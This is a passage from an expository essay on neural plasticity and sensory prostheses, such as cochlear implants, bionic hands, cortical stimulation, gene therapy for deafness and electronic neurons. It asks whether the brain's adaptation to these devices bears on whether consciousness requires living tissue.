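Of these results, the drifting pitch in hybrid users best supports the view that adaptation is evidence for the artificial-parts claim. The electrode stayed in place, but the pitch users heard from it came to depend on the frequencies the software assigned to it. This fits the idea that what a part does matters more to experience than what it is made of or where it is. However, the new pitch depended on changes in living neurons, so someone who thinks only neurons can carry experience can explain the result equally well.

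The same result supports the view that adaptation undercuts the claim, because a sensation changed while the hardware stayed the same. The rat results also support it, since altering the brain was enough to speed up learning. But the lasting shift in the Dorman study fits this view less well. The sound had hardly improved for those women, and much of the apparent improvement was a change in what they considered normal. The retuned implants fit even less well, because changing the device improved the sound at once after years of learning had failed to. The progress of Carlyon's users doesn't clearly support either side, because stronger current could explain it.

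People who think adaptation leaves the question open can accept all of this, since they expect a brain to adapt this way to any unfamiliar signal. They would add that the persistent shifts come from where surgeons can place electrodes and how engineers divide the frequencies among them, so a badly placed array of living cells might sound just as squeaky.

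## How far does the brain remap implant signals?

Touch is a simpler test of remapping than pitch because people can point to where they feel it. If the brain can remap an implant's signals, users who first feel a touch in the wrong place should come to feel it in the right place with practice. The pitch that cochlear implant users heard came to match the device's settings in some users but not in others, and the felt location of touch has shifted much less than pitch.

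### Touching with the thumb, feeling it elsewhere

A surgeon who puts an electrode on a nerve can't choose where on the missing hand the patient will feel the current, because that depends on which nerve fibres are nearby. In *Chronic Use of a Sensitized Bionic Hand Does Not Remap the Sense of Touch*, Ortiz-Catalan, Mastinu and colleagues (2020) tested whether everyday use would correct the mismatch between where the prosthetic hand is touched and where the patient feels it.

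There was some reason to think the brain might remap an implant's signals. When researchers sewed two of a monkey's fingers together, so that both touched the same things at the same time, the fingers' separate areas in the cortical map merged. Similarly, someone who keeps seeing their bionic thumb touch a cup but feels the touch on their middle finger might come to feel it on the thumb.

The participants were three men in their forties who had lost an arm above the elbow. Each had a prosthesis anchored to the bone, with electrodes around the nerves in his stump. Sensors on the prosthetic thumb controlled one electrode contact, and a firmer press produced faster pulses. The men wore the arm for 13 to 18 hours a day.

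| Participant | Where he felt a touch on the thumb sensor | Stimulation per day | Follow-up with touch switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge of the palm, below the little finger | 20 minutes | 28 months |
| 2 | Lower pad of the thumb | 59 minutes | 8 months |
| 3 | End of the middle finger | 45 minutes | 10 months |

The researchers had tracked these locations for 6 to 27 months before they connected the sensors, so they knew how much the men's answers varied without sensors. At each test they gave a faint pulse, which felt like the tip of a pen, and the man marked where he felt it on a picture of a hand.

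The spot typically moved a millimetre or less between tests. Small steps could still add up to a slow drift, so the researchers divided the straight-line distance from the first mark to the last by the total length of the path. A steady drift in one direction gives a ratio near 1, and aimless wandering gives a much lower one. The men's ratios were no higher than random steps would produce.

The men did get better at telling pulse rates apart, and they described the arm as part of themselves. One said, "I don't carry it; it is me". So a user can learn to use a signal and come to regard the device as part of himself while still feeling the touch in the wrong place.

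Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues consider two reasons the test might have missed a capacity for remapping. The men may not have looked at the hand often enough to notice the error. It is also possible that a touch felt on the middle finger didn't seem wrong, because a grasp usually brings the thumb and fingers into contact at about the same time. They think the second explanation is unlikely because two of the men felt the touch away from the fingertips. They accept that deliberate training, with a visual cue at the intended spot, might still lead to remapping.

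In *Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms*, two people took touch-enabled arms home. Afterward, one felt the missing hand at 92% of the tested points on the reinnervated skin, up from 79%, and the other at 80%, up from 59%. A third person, who served as a control, showed no significant change.

In this study, however, the prosthesis's sensors already closely matched the places where users felt the touch. Regular use seems to have strengthened and extended a correct arrangement, which is a smaller achievement than correcting a wrong one. Some of the change may also have occurred in the skin's nerve endings rather than in the brain.

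### Ten years of stimulating the touch cortex

An electrode in the touch cortex bypasses the nerves and spinal cord. Greenspon, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation*, mapped the sensations such electrodes produced in three people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. A single electrode typically produced a feeling with a definite centre and vague edges. The participants felt it in the part of the hand that the neurons around the electrode normally serve, and its location stayed stable throughout the study.

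In July 2026, Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues reported on five people who had lived with such implants for 2 to 10 years (*Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*). The researchers had delivered more than 168 million pulses. The current a person needed to feel anything rose by about 3.5 microamperes a year, and on average 64% of the electrodes still worked at the end. The quality of the sensations and the area of the hand they covered stayed consistent. According to UPMC's *Pitt study shows brain stimulation restores touch* (2026), the sensations never shifted to other parts of the body.

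Sensations produced by stimulating the touch cortex have stayed stable for ten years, but this is weaker evidence against remapping than it seems. Researchers can connect a sensor on a robotic finger to an electrode that produces a feeling in the same finger, so the brain has no error to correct. The bionic thumb was a better test because it gave the brain a reason to move the sensation, and the sensation stayed where it was.

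In the touch cortex studies, people's injuries had interrupted the normal signals from their hands. Years later, the hand area still produced feelings in the hand and had not become an area for feeling the face or the shoulder.

The rising current is probably not a form of learning or forgetting. *The Long-Term Stability of Intracortical Microstimulation and the Foreign Body Response* describes rats that reported faint stimulation for up to 40 weeks. The current they needed fell for the first seven weeks, then held steady or rose, depending on the electrode's cortical layer. Scar tissue also forms around electrodes, so a user's sensitivity can change even if the rest of the brain has learned nothing.

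The position of an electrode largely determines where a person feels a touch, but the device can change how the touch feels by varying the pattern of current. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three men with paralysis in all four limbs adjusted their own stimulation until it suited a virtual object, without knowing which settings they were changing. They could later match the patterns to the objects without visual cues more often than chance would allow, and they confused objects that would feel alike.

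### Slow changes in restored sight

Retinal implants require more learning because their signal is badly distorted. In a healthy retina, some cells fire when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. An implant's current tends to excite both kinds at once, which rarely happens in a healthy eye.

Most users lost their sight as adults to retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells. *Neuroplasticity in adult human visual cortex* (2020) reviews brain scans of such people and reports that their primary visual cortex slowly came to respond to the implant. The authors take this as a sign that adults keep considerable plasticity.

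But a visual area that responds to a visual signal is resuming its earlier function. A stronger response doesn't show that a spot of light has moved or come to look different, and these users had decades of normal sight before they went blind. People without that history tend to do worse. *Visual BOLD Response in Late Blind Subjects with Argus II Retinal Prosthesis* cites the case of a man who went blind at three and regained his sight 40 years later by other means. His brain showed very limited plasticity, especially in the primary visual cortex, and that plasticity depended on his few early years of sight.

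Learning to cope with a distorted signal doesn't require an implant. In *Learning to see again*, Esquenazi, Meier and colleagues (2021) studied this learning in sighted volunteers with healthy retinas and no implants, using images that simulate the abnormal mixture of "brighter" and "darker" signals.

*The unexpected sight* describes a trial of a visual-cortex implant in a man who was blind from damage to both optic nerves. The researchers stimulated his visual cortex to produce artificial spots of light and did not expect his natural vision to improve. After the sessions began, he regained enough natural sight to perceive light and movement and to read large characters.

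He was the only one of four participants to improve in this way. He was also the only one with any pupil reflex at the start, a faint one in his left eye, so some of his optic nerve had presumably survived. One case can't show that the stimulation caused the recovery. If it did, the implant was treating the tissue. A user's improvement could then mean either that the brain learned to use the device's signals or that the current made it better at using its own.

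### Learning an arbitrary code

The experiment that comes closest to pure learning used a stimulation code that monkeys had never experienced before. In *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (2014), Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes describe how current through several electrodes continuously signaled where a monkey's hand was relative to a target the animal couldn't see.

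The University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute's *Learning to integrate sensory signals* summarises the training. The monkeys first learned to reach for the target using vision. The researchers then gave them vision and stimulation together, so that the two signals always agreed. When the researchers took the vision away, the monkeys could still make precise movements using the stimulation alone.

When both signals were available, the monkeys combined them in the way that gives the smallest average error. The rule is to give more weight to the more reliable signal:

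weight on vision = variance of stimulation ÷ (variance of vision + variance of stimulation)

The variance measures how widely a signal's estimates scatter. In an invented example, vision typically misses by 2 cm and the stimulation by 4 cm. The variances are 4 and 16, so vision gets a weight of 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, and the stimulation gets 0.2. The combined estimate typically misses by about 1.8 cm, better than either signal alone. People and animals combine their natural senses in much the same way. To do this with an artificial signal, the monkeys' brains had to learn what the signal meant and how much to rely on it.

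This is impressive learning, but it needn't involve remapping. A monkey can't say what the stimulation feels like. It may have felt a buzzing in its palm throughout and only learned what the buzzing meant, as people do with Morse code.

*Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review of such experiments, distinguishes a trained signal that an animal can use as a cue from one that reproduces a natural sensation. In one example, owl monkeys learned to tell four patterns of stimulation apart and used them to work out which of two doors had food behind it, presumably without the stimulation coming to feel like a door.

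According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, most experiments with artificial sensation in animals require some training. This need for training is weaker evidence for plasticity than it seems, because animals also need training to report an ordinary touch.

The brain's existing maps also limit which new codes it can learn. In *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback*, Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues (2023) trained mice to move a virtual cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. The mice couldn't see the cursor's position, so the researchers signalled it by shining patterns of light on the touch cortex to activate neurons there. The mice learned the task only when the pattern moved smoothly across the cortical map, from each patch to the one beside it.

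### Can a patch of cortex change its job?

These findings belong to a wider dispute about takeover, where remaining tissue comes to do the job of a lost or replaced part. For Makin and Krakauer, an area has truly reorganised only if it receives a kind of input it didn't have before, processes that input in a way it couldn't before, and the change affects behaviour. They argue that none of the famous cases meets all three conditions.

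One of their examples is from mice, which have a separate patch of cortex for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed the patch for one whisker, neurons in neighbouring patches seemed to take over, but they had already responded to that whisker before the stroke. Their responses grew stronger only if researchers plucked out all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. No additional neurons began responding to it.

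The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer is an experiment on newborn ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed a map of line orientations, which normally occurs only in the visual cortex. As adults, the ferrets could use this pathway to tell a light from a sound, and they lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex.

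Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex was doing visual work. They reply that detecting a light is a simple task that doesn't require a map of orientations, and that the auditory and visual areas have similar basic wiring to begin with. This seems a fair account of the behaviour, but in giving it they concede that at least some cortex can handle a kind of signal it would never normally receive. The change also required surgery on a newborn animal, whereas most of the implant users described here are adults.

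Evidence from deaf cats bears more directly on implants. Some cats that are deaf from birth are unusually good at locating things at the edge of their vision, and they lose this advantage when researchers cool a part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds. This area still seems to work out where things are, but with signals from the eyes. When researchers gave congenitally deaf cats cochlear implants, a nearby auditory area responded to the new signals about as well as it did in hearing cats, so a lifetime of deafness had not turned it into visual cortex.

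Schone and colleagues' three participants kept much the same hand and lip maps after amputation. The researchers also trained a computer program on scans taken before the operation, then used it to identify which phantom finger each person was trying to move. At the participants' last scans, it was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time. Even the 67%, from a scan five years after the operation, was well above chance. Another 26 people, who had lost an arm an average of 23 years earlier, had similar maps.

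Other findings, however, suggest that the brain can remap touch after it loses input from a limb. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* describes monkeys in which the brain's hand area began to respond to touches on the lower face after researchers cut off input from the arm. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, researchers brushed amputees' faces with a cotton swab, and 42% of those who had lost an arm or hand felt something in the missing limb.

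Both sets of findings could be right. The monkeys' hand area responded much more weakly to the face than the face's own area did, so the change may have only unmasked existing connections, and the hand's own map could survive alongside them. Schone and colleagues measured activity while people moved their lips or tried to move their fingers. Trying to move sends signals to the touch cortex from elsewhere in the brain, which may keep the map active even though nothing arrives from the hand. Some researchers think that preservation and reorganisation coexist, and Schone and colleagues say the debate is unresolved.

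The disagreement matters less for implants than it may seem. If faint old connections can strengthen, users can get better at using a signal the cortex was already equipped to handle. That is quite different from an adult brain moving a sensation from the middle finger to the thumb to make the device work better.

### Dominance and deference

In their 2003 paper *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë asked what a person experiences when signals from a new source reach a patch of cortex. They call it cortical dominance if the experience is still the kind that the patch has always produced, and cortical deference if the experience comes to match the new source.

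Their example of dominance is the amputee who feels a stroke on the face as a stroke on the missing arm too. They interpret this as signals from the face reaching the arm's patch of cortex, which still produces the feeling of an arm. The results from Schone and colleagues cast some doubt on this interpretation, but touch-cortex implants now provide a clearer example. Brains did not evolve to receive current from an implant, yet the person feels it as a touch on the hand.

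Hurley and Noë's example of deference is the activity in the visual cortex when people blind from birth or early childhood read Braille. When researchers briefly disrupted that area with a magnetic pulse through the skull, the readers made more errors and reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense. The same disruption didn't affect touch in sighted people. Hurley and Noë conclude that activity in these readers' visual cortex has come to be felt as touch.

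Makin and Krakauer are not convinced that the primary visual cortex has become a touch area in blind people. Disrupting the visual cortex interfered with Braille reading more than disrupting the touch area for the reading hand did, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Later work found that disrupting it also impairs blind people's processing of word meanings, so the errors may have been partly errors of language. The effects of a magnetic pulse also spread beyond its target. These are good reasons for doubt, although a problem with language doesn't obviously explain why someone would feel extra dots.

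Hurley and Noë considered whether age might explain the difference, with experience changing to match the new input in young brains (deference) but not in mature ones (dominance). People who went blind at about 14 or 15 showed no activity in the visual cortex when they read Braille, which fits this idea. Hurley and Noë thought the pattern would still need explaining even if it held.

Their own explanation is that the quality of an experience depends on how sensations change as a person moves. For example, things swing to the right in the visual field when someone turns left, but nothing similar happens with touch. When the link between movement and sensation changes, the experience should change too, as long as the person is active enough to master the new pattern.

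Part of the evidence comes from a man who wore goggles that swapped left and right. After a lot of cycling in them, buildings on his left appeared on his left again, but the writing on their signs was still reversed. He had to practise reading before the writing looked the right way round too.

The bionic hand fits this explanation poorly. The three men used their hands actively, making more than a hundred grasps a day, yet the place where they felt the touch never shifted to match their actions. Hurley and Noë could reply that the pattern barely changed, since closing a hand around a cup produces a touch at about the right moment whichever finger the person feels it in. The man with the goggles, by contrast, could hardly ignore his mistakes, and he followed a rigorous training programme.

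If Noë is right that experience depends on the whole loop through body and world, an implant might count as part of the machinery of consciousness. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* reports that he and Hurley argued for this view partly from neural plasticity. But in their 2003 paper, Hurley and Noë say that deference is compatible with experience depending entirely on what happens in the brain, because the same area can be in very different states. They also set aside why brain activity comes with any experience at all. They propose an explanation of why an experience is like touching rather than seeing, which is a separate question from whether silicon could take part in either.

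### What a fixed sensation implies

If dominance is typical in adults, much of the confound disappears for percepts of this kind. If a man felt a touch at the edge of his palm on the first day and still feels it there 28 months later, learning can't explain its location. A table of felt locations, laid out like the earlier table of invented word scores, would have the same values in the trained and untrained columns.

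The brain's learning was the main rival to the artificial-parts claim as an explanation for what implant users experience, and here it explains very little. That doesn't show that the device carries any of the experience, though, and the reason the sensation stays put suggests that the tissue does.

Two electrodes on the same array in the touch cortex can be made of the same metal and carry the same current, yet a person may feel one in the thumb and the other in the ring finger. The difference must come from the neurons around them. If engineers swapped the stimulator for another model that delivered the same pulses, the sensations would presumably stay in the same fingers. The device determines when a touch is felt and how strong it is, and it can influence the texture, but it could do all of that just by causing the experience, without being part of its physical basis.

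Strong remapping would have given the claim more support, as the drifting pitch of the hybrid implant users did, but living neurons would still have done the remapping.

If stimulating a patch of cortex keeps producing a feeling in the thumb, that doesn't show that the cells have to be alive. The patch may produce the feeling because its output goes to the same places that the thumb's signals have always gone. In that case, a chip with the same connections might produce the same feeling, unless something about living cells matters as well. Stimulating the patch can't distinguish these possibilities, because the living neurons are still there.

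## Does the same learning follow when the repair is biological?

Dobkin's brain needed months to make good use of his implant. This could be because the new part was electronic or only because its signal was unfamiliar, and his case alone can't show which. Separating the two requires a comparison with people who get a living part back. If they also need months of learning, then brains respond this way to any new or altered signal, and implant users' progress isn't evidence of anything special about artificial material. If a living part that sent an equally strange signal worked well from the first day, that would be some evidence that the material matters.

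### Gene therapy for deafness

Some children are born deaf with intact hair cells because mutations in a gene called *OTOF* deprive the cells of otoferlin, a protein they need to pass signals to the auditory nerve. Surgeons can now inject the cochlea with harmless viruses that carry a working copy of the gene. The child's own hair cells then make the protein, with no electronic part involved.

In *Bilateral gene therapy in children with autosomal recessive deafness 9*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) treated both ears of five children aged 1 to 11, none of whom had a cochlear implant. They used electrodes on the scalp to find the quietest sound that produced a response in the brainstem. They also used questionnaires to score everyday listening, such as whether a child turns when someone calls their name. The table covers the oldest child and a boy of two and a half.

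| Time after treatment | Girl, 11: quietest effective sound | Girl: listening score (out of 40) | Boy, 2: quietest effective sound | Boy: listening score (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No response at loudest level | 1 | No response at loudest level | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 63 dB | 8 | 60–63 dB | 21 |
| 13 weeks | 63 dB | 17 | 58–60 dB | 32 |
| 26 weeks | 58 dB | 28 | 50–55 dB | 35 |

Between 6 and 26 weeks, the girl's ears became only about 5 decibels more sensitive, but her listening score more than tripled. At 26 weeks she still recognised just 2% of single-syllable words and no sentences. She identified 31% of Mandarin tones, which is not much better than guessing if the test offered all four. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that she began to use single words.

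Younger children have done better. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Treating Hearing Loss*, cite two from an earlier trial who recognised 74% and 54% of single-syllable words after 26 weeks, using only the treated ear. They also pooled the hearing tests from three trials and fitted a curve to the average improvement:

improvement after *t* months ≈ 52.4 × (1 − e^(−*t*/0.74)) decibels

On this curve, the ears make about 85% of their eventual gain by six weeks. Yet in a brain-imaging study that Zeng and colleagues describe, cortical activity was about the same at four to six weeks as before treatment, and was higher at 13 and 26 weeks. So hearing sensitivity returned before the cortex changed, as one would expect if the brain had to learn to use a living ear too.

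The ear may also have contributed to the later progress. In one group of treated patients, sound produced a brainstem response in all 15 ears, but the first wave of that response, which comes from the auditory nerve, was detectable in only two. Zeng and colleagues think the therapy may only partly repair the connection between hair cells and the nerve, so that the brain receives slow changes in loudness but not fine timing.

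The repair can also keep improving for a long time. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* describes a 2026 trial with 42 participants aged from under 1 to 32. About 90% gained hearing, mostly within weeks, and their hearing kept improving. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), more than half had normal hearing after two and a half years. The repaired ear and the brain can both change over the same months, whereas an implant's hardware stays the same while its user learns.

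### Gene therapy and implants compared

A 2025 study in *JAMA Neurology* compared 11 children who had gene therapy with 61 who had cochlear implants. Feldman (2025), in *From Implants to Editing*, reports that the researchers matched the children on how long they had been deaf, how much they could hear and how well they spoke before treatment. The two groups had similar results at three months. HMP Global Learning Network's *Gene Therapy May Offer an Effective Alternative to Cochlear Implantation* gives median scores on a listening questionnaire of 31 for gene therapy and 23.5 for implants at six months, and 32 and 28 at a year.

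Both groups learned over months, and the children with living repairs learned faster. Feldman describes this as gene therapy accelerating the brain's adaptation. A clearer signal would explain the difference just as well as brains taking more readily to living parts, the explanation someone who favours living tissue might give. Current from an implant's electrodes spreads widely through the cochlea and blurs neighbouring pitches, and repaired hair cells should blur them much less.

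The difference may also be small. Zeng and colleagues note that at 12 months the gene therapy group was marginally ahead on 3 of 46 tasks. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce about two such results at the usual significance threshold. The questionnaires showed a bigger gap, but they rely on parents, who knew which treatment their child had received.

These children also differ from Dobkin, who already knew English and had to learn how it sounded through an implant. A child born deaf has to learn what words are. The 11-year-old girl's slow progress could therefore come mostly from learning a first language late, so we can't use it to estimate how long an adult who once heard normally would need after a biological repair. The 2026 trial included three adults, two of whom gained some hearing, but people with this condition are deaf from birth, so we can't use their results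 for that estimate either.

### A living ear with a distorted signal

In auditory neuropathy, sound reaches the inner ear but the signals that leave it are weak or badly timed. Patients often say they can hear people but can't understand them. *OTOF* mutations are one cause, and with some milder mutations, hearing gets worse with heat or fever.

*Temperature-sensitive auditory neuropathy* describes patients of this kind whom doctors followed for 5 to 21 years. Most came to hear better without an implant or gene therapy. One improved by more than 50 decibels in both ears, from profound deafness to moderate hearing loss. After years of listening through entirely living ears, this patient still recognised only 8% of speech.

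Zeng and colleagues report that cochlear implants work particularly well for auditory neuropathy, because they bypass the faulty connection and make the nerve fire in step with the sound. For these patients, the electronic part can deliver a better signal than the living one. How much a brain can do with a new part seems to depend on the signal the part sends, and living parts have no automatic advantage.

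### Sight after cataract surgery

Project Prakash finds children in India who have been blind from birth with treatable conditions such as cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. According to *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, the project had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on more than 400 by 2013. Researchers study how the children learn to see after surgery.

In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues reported on five of them, aged 8 to 17. Within two days of the operation, each child felt a toy-like block without seeing it and then tried to pick it out by sight from a pair. They were right 58% of the time, little better than guessing. They could see the shapes well enough, because they scored 92% when they saw the first block instead of feeling it. They had to learn which sights went with which touches, and those the researchers could retest did far better after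 as little as five days.

Some uses of sight do not seem to depend on having seen early in life. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* tested seven people born with dense cataracts, most of them blind for many years before surgery, and found that the illusion affected them normally.

Other abilities may never fully develop. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that if kittens can't see through one eye early in life, few neurons in the visual cortex will later respond to that eye. Many Prakash patients likewise never gain sharp vision, even though their new lenses are clear.

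Those lenses are artificial, so cataract surgery isn't strictly a biological repair. The surgeon removes the cloudy lens and usually puts in a plastic one, while everything from the retina inward remains the patient's own. Older people who develop cataracts after a lifetime of normal sight receive the same kind of lens, and most see well within days. A child blind from birth has much more to learn, and that difference comes from the history of the eye and brain rather than from the lens.

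### Touch after nerve repair and hand transplants

Nerve injuries provide a closer comparison with the bionic hands. When a crush damages the fibres in a nerve but leaves their sheaths intact, the fibres can grow back along their old routes, and feeling usually returns to the right places. If a knife cuts through the nerve, a surgeon can stitch the ends together, but many fibres then grow into the wrong sheaths. A patient touched on the index finger may feel it on the middle one.

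Whether a nerve has been crushed or cut and repaired, the patient's own living fibres grow back at roughly a millimetre a day. The main difference is whether the signals arrive in their old order. In experiments on adult monkeys, the map of the hand in the touch cortex returned to nearly its old layout after a crush, but stayed patchy and disordered after a cut and repair.

Therapists train patients with repaired nerves by touching the hand, first while the patient watches and then with the patient's eyes closed. Many patients get better at saying where the touch was, but adults seldom regain normal feeling. Children recover much better, perhaps because their brains are more plastic, although their nerves also have a shorter distance to grow.

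The three men with bionic hands kept feeling a touch on the thumb sensor in the wrong place for months or years. Adults with repaired nerves can also keep feeling touch in the wrong place, so a limit on what the adult brain can relearn explains both cases, rather than the artificial material of the electrodes.

After a hand transplant, the recipient's nerves have to grow into the donor hand. In 2008, Scott Frey and colleagues described a man who had received a hand 35 years after losing his own. Four months after the operation, touching the new palm already activated the part of his touch cortex that normally serves the hand. This fits the evidence that the brain's map of a hand can outlast the hand, but it doesn't mean he could feel things normally. Recipients generally regain a basic sense of touch, pain and temperature over the first year or so, while finer touch takes longer and may never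 return. Recovery takes time partly because the nerves have to grow and probably partly because the brain has to learn. These two effects are hard to separate, as are the contributions of the device and the brain in an implant user.

### Turning the world upside down

Distorting glasses change only the signal, and no part of the body needs repair. Someone who puts on prisms that shift everything to the right at first throws a ball too far to the right. After a few dozen throws, the ball lands on target. When the prisms come off, the person throws too far to the left, which shows that the correction had become automatic.

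In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore a lens over the other that turned the scene upside down. His longest experiment lasted eight days. At first he reached the wrong way for things, but by the end he moved about easily, and he reported that things sometimes looked upright, especially when he was active. Later experimenters in Innsbruck described people who could ski or cycle in inverting goggles, some of whom also said that the world had turned the right way up.

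Researchers dispute whether vision itself ever turns upright. When Stratton took the lens off, the scene bewildered him, but he didn't quite feel that things were upside down, though he presumably would have if his vision had flipped. He may have learned where to reach and stopped noticing how things looked. His reports raise the same difficulty as those of Dennett's coffee tasters, because "upright" could describe either a changed image or a changed standard for judging it.

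David Linden and colleagues looked for a test that didn't rely on the word. In 1999 they reported on four people who wore inverting glasses for six to ten days. All four quickly relearned how to move, but none said their vision had turned upright. The researchers also showed them shaded shapes. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump and one that is bright at the bottom looks like a dent. The wearers' answers showed they were still seeing the inverted image, and brain scans showed no change in the layout of the early visual areas.

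Four people are too few to prove that vision never flips, and longer wear might have a different effect. Vision may also not adapt all at once. For the cyclist in left-right reversing goggles whom Hurley and Noë describe, buildings looked the right way round before writing did. But nobody disputes the learned movements, and they show that a changed signal can require days of learning even when the whole nervous system is original and intact.

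### What a fair comparison would need

None of these cases closely matches that of an adult with a new implant. The patients in the gene therapy and Prakash studies were mostly children who had been deaf or blind since birth, and long deprivation early in life affects the brain in ways that later loss does not. A repaired ear or a clear lens also usually delivers a much richer signal than 22 electrodes. If people learned faster after a biological repair, we wouldn't know whether the living tissue or the richer signal was the reason.

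A fair comparison would give a living part to one group and an artificial part to a similar group, make sure both parts delivered equally distorted signals, and measure how quickly each group learned. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the ideal comparison would give the same patient a cochlear implant in one ear and gene therapy in the other at the same time. This would match age, deprivation and language perfectly, but they say no such data exist.

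Some children have received gene therapy in one ear and a cochlear implant in the other. Audiology World News reports one such case, a British girl named Opal Sandy. The *JAMA Neurology* study also included children with both treatments. With their implants switched off, they could follow two-syllable words in about 6 decibels more noise than children who relied on a single implant. But their two ears still sent the brain very different signals.

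Researchers have come closer by degrading the signal for people with healthy ears. In 1999, Stuart Rosen and colleagues reduced recorded speech to four bands of noise, roughly as an implant does, and shifted it upward in frequency to imitate an implant that delivers frequencies to the wrong places in the cochlea. Listeners recognised 64% of the words in sentences without the shift, but only 1% with it. After about three hours of practice, they recognised 30% of the shifted words.

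Their hair cells were alive and healthy throughout, yet at first they were about as lost as Dobkin was with his list of vegetables. The volunteers with healthy retinas who learned to use simulated implant images are a similar case in vision.

These simulations copy the sound or picture that an implant conveys, but not what happens in the nerve. Electric current makes many fibres fire together in a way that hair cells don't. To narrow this gap, researchers could train hearing volunteers on speech altered to resemble the sounds that the women in the Dorman study matched to their implants. They could then compare the volunteers' progress with that of new implant users who had previously heard normally. If the two groups learned at the same rate, the implant's material would explain little about the learning.

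### What the control rules out

The table sorts the clearest cases by the kind of part and the kind of signal it delivers.

| | Signal close to the original | Distorted signal |
|---|---|---|
| Living part | Crushed nerve that regrows: touch mostly returns to the right place | Cut and repaired nerve: touch often misplaced, with slow and partial relearning |
| Artificial part | Plastic lens in an adult who used to see well: clear sight within days | Cochlear implant: months of learning |

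The amount of learning varies much more between the columns than between the rows. The plastic lens is the weakest entry because it only focuses light and isn't part of the nervous system. Chalmers's silicon neurons would have to deliver a signal close to the original from inside the nervous system, and no artificial part does that yet.

This is a serious problem for the argument that adaptation undercuts the artificial-parts claim. The 11-year-old girl's ears had mostly recovered by six weeks, and most of her progress in listening came later. By the argument from difference, her brain did the essential work and her hair cells only supplied input. That may well be true, but her hair cells are alive. Since the argument applies equally to living cells and electrodes, it can't show that electrodes fall short because they aren't alive.

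Stratton's lens and the monkeys' rake pose the same problem for the opposite argument, that a device becomes part of its user's mind once the brain has learned to use it. Stratton's brain adapted to the lens, but none of his visual experience occurred in the lens.

These cases support the view that adaptation leaves open whether consciousness needs living tissue more than they support the other positions, because its supporters expected brains to have to learn any unfamiliar signal, whatever its source.

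These cases aren't evidence that silicon can support consciousness, though. Gene therapy patients, newly sighted children, people with repaired nerves and wearers of inverting goggles all learned with living brains, and they would have had to learn the same way even if only living brains could be conscious.

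## Can an artificial part do the job without the brain's learning?

A cochlear implant delivers signals at the edge of the nervous system, and the brain has to learn to interpret them. In a few experiments, mostly on animals, researchers have instead put an electronic circuit inside the nervous system, where it exchanges signals with living neurons. They adjusted the circuit to suit the tissue in advance, or built it to learn, so that the tissue had little or nothing to learn.

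### An electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit

In the California spiny lobster, 14 neurons control the muscles around part of the stomach. The neurons fire in rhythmic bursts, making the muscles contract in a pattern that moves shredded food towards the gut. Biologists already knew how the cells were connected, so this was a good circuit for testing an artificial part.

A team at the University of California, San Diego first recorded the voltages of cells isolated from the rest of the circuit. As Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) explain in *Physics and Medicine*, three or four variables were typically enough to describe each cell's activity. The team then built an electronic neuron from a simple circuit that solves three equations. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give them in roughly this form:

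dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here *x* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *y* is a fast current and *z* is a slow one. *I* is a steady input current, and the other letters are constants. The first two equations produce rapid spikes. While the cell is spiking, *z* slowly builds up and lowers the voltage until the spikes stop. Then *z* decays and the next burst begins. According to UCSD (1999), a detailed biological description of the cell would involve hundreds of variables, and the parts for the electronic version cost $7.50.

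In the spring of 1999 the team replaced a living neuron they had deliberately damaged with the electronic one. This restored the circuit's natural rhythm, after the remaining cells had fired too irregularly for the muscles to use their signals. Selverston (2000), in *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons*, likewise reports that electronic neurons restored patterns that had stopped when key cells were removed. In the version Attila Szűcs and colleagues published in 2000, the electronic cell replaced the AB neuron, which fires in bursts by itself, and worked with an isolated pair of the living neurons that the AB neuron normally drives. Pinto and colleagues credit an earlier group with substituting a computer model for several cells in the same circuit, although the university announced the team's work as the first of its kind.

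The living cells probably didn't have to learn anything. Pinto and colleagues also connected two electronic neurons, which can't learn, with a current proportional to the difference between their voltages. Each fired chaotically on its own, but over a middle range of connection strengths both settled into regular, synchronized bursts. So a steady rhythm can come from the coupling between cells, without any change in a synapse.

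Pinto and colleagues did the adapting themselves, beforehand. Even neurons of the same kind produce differently shaped signals, so they adjusted the electronic neuron's output to suit the particular cell they connected it to. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017) say in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* that doing this by hand is often slow and difficult, which is a serious problem when the tissue survives for only a limited time.

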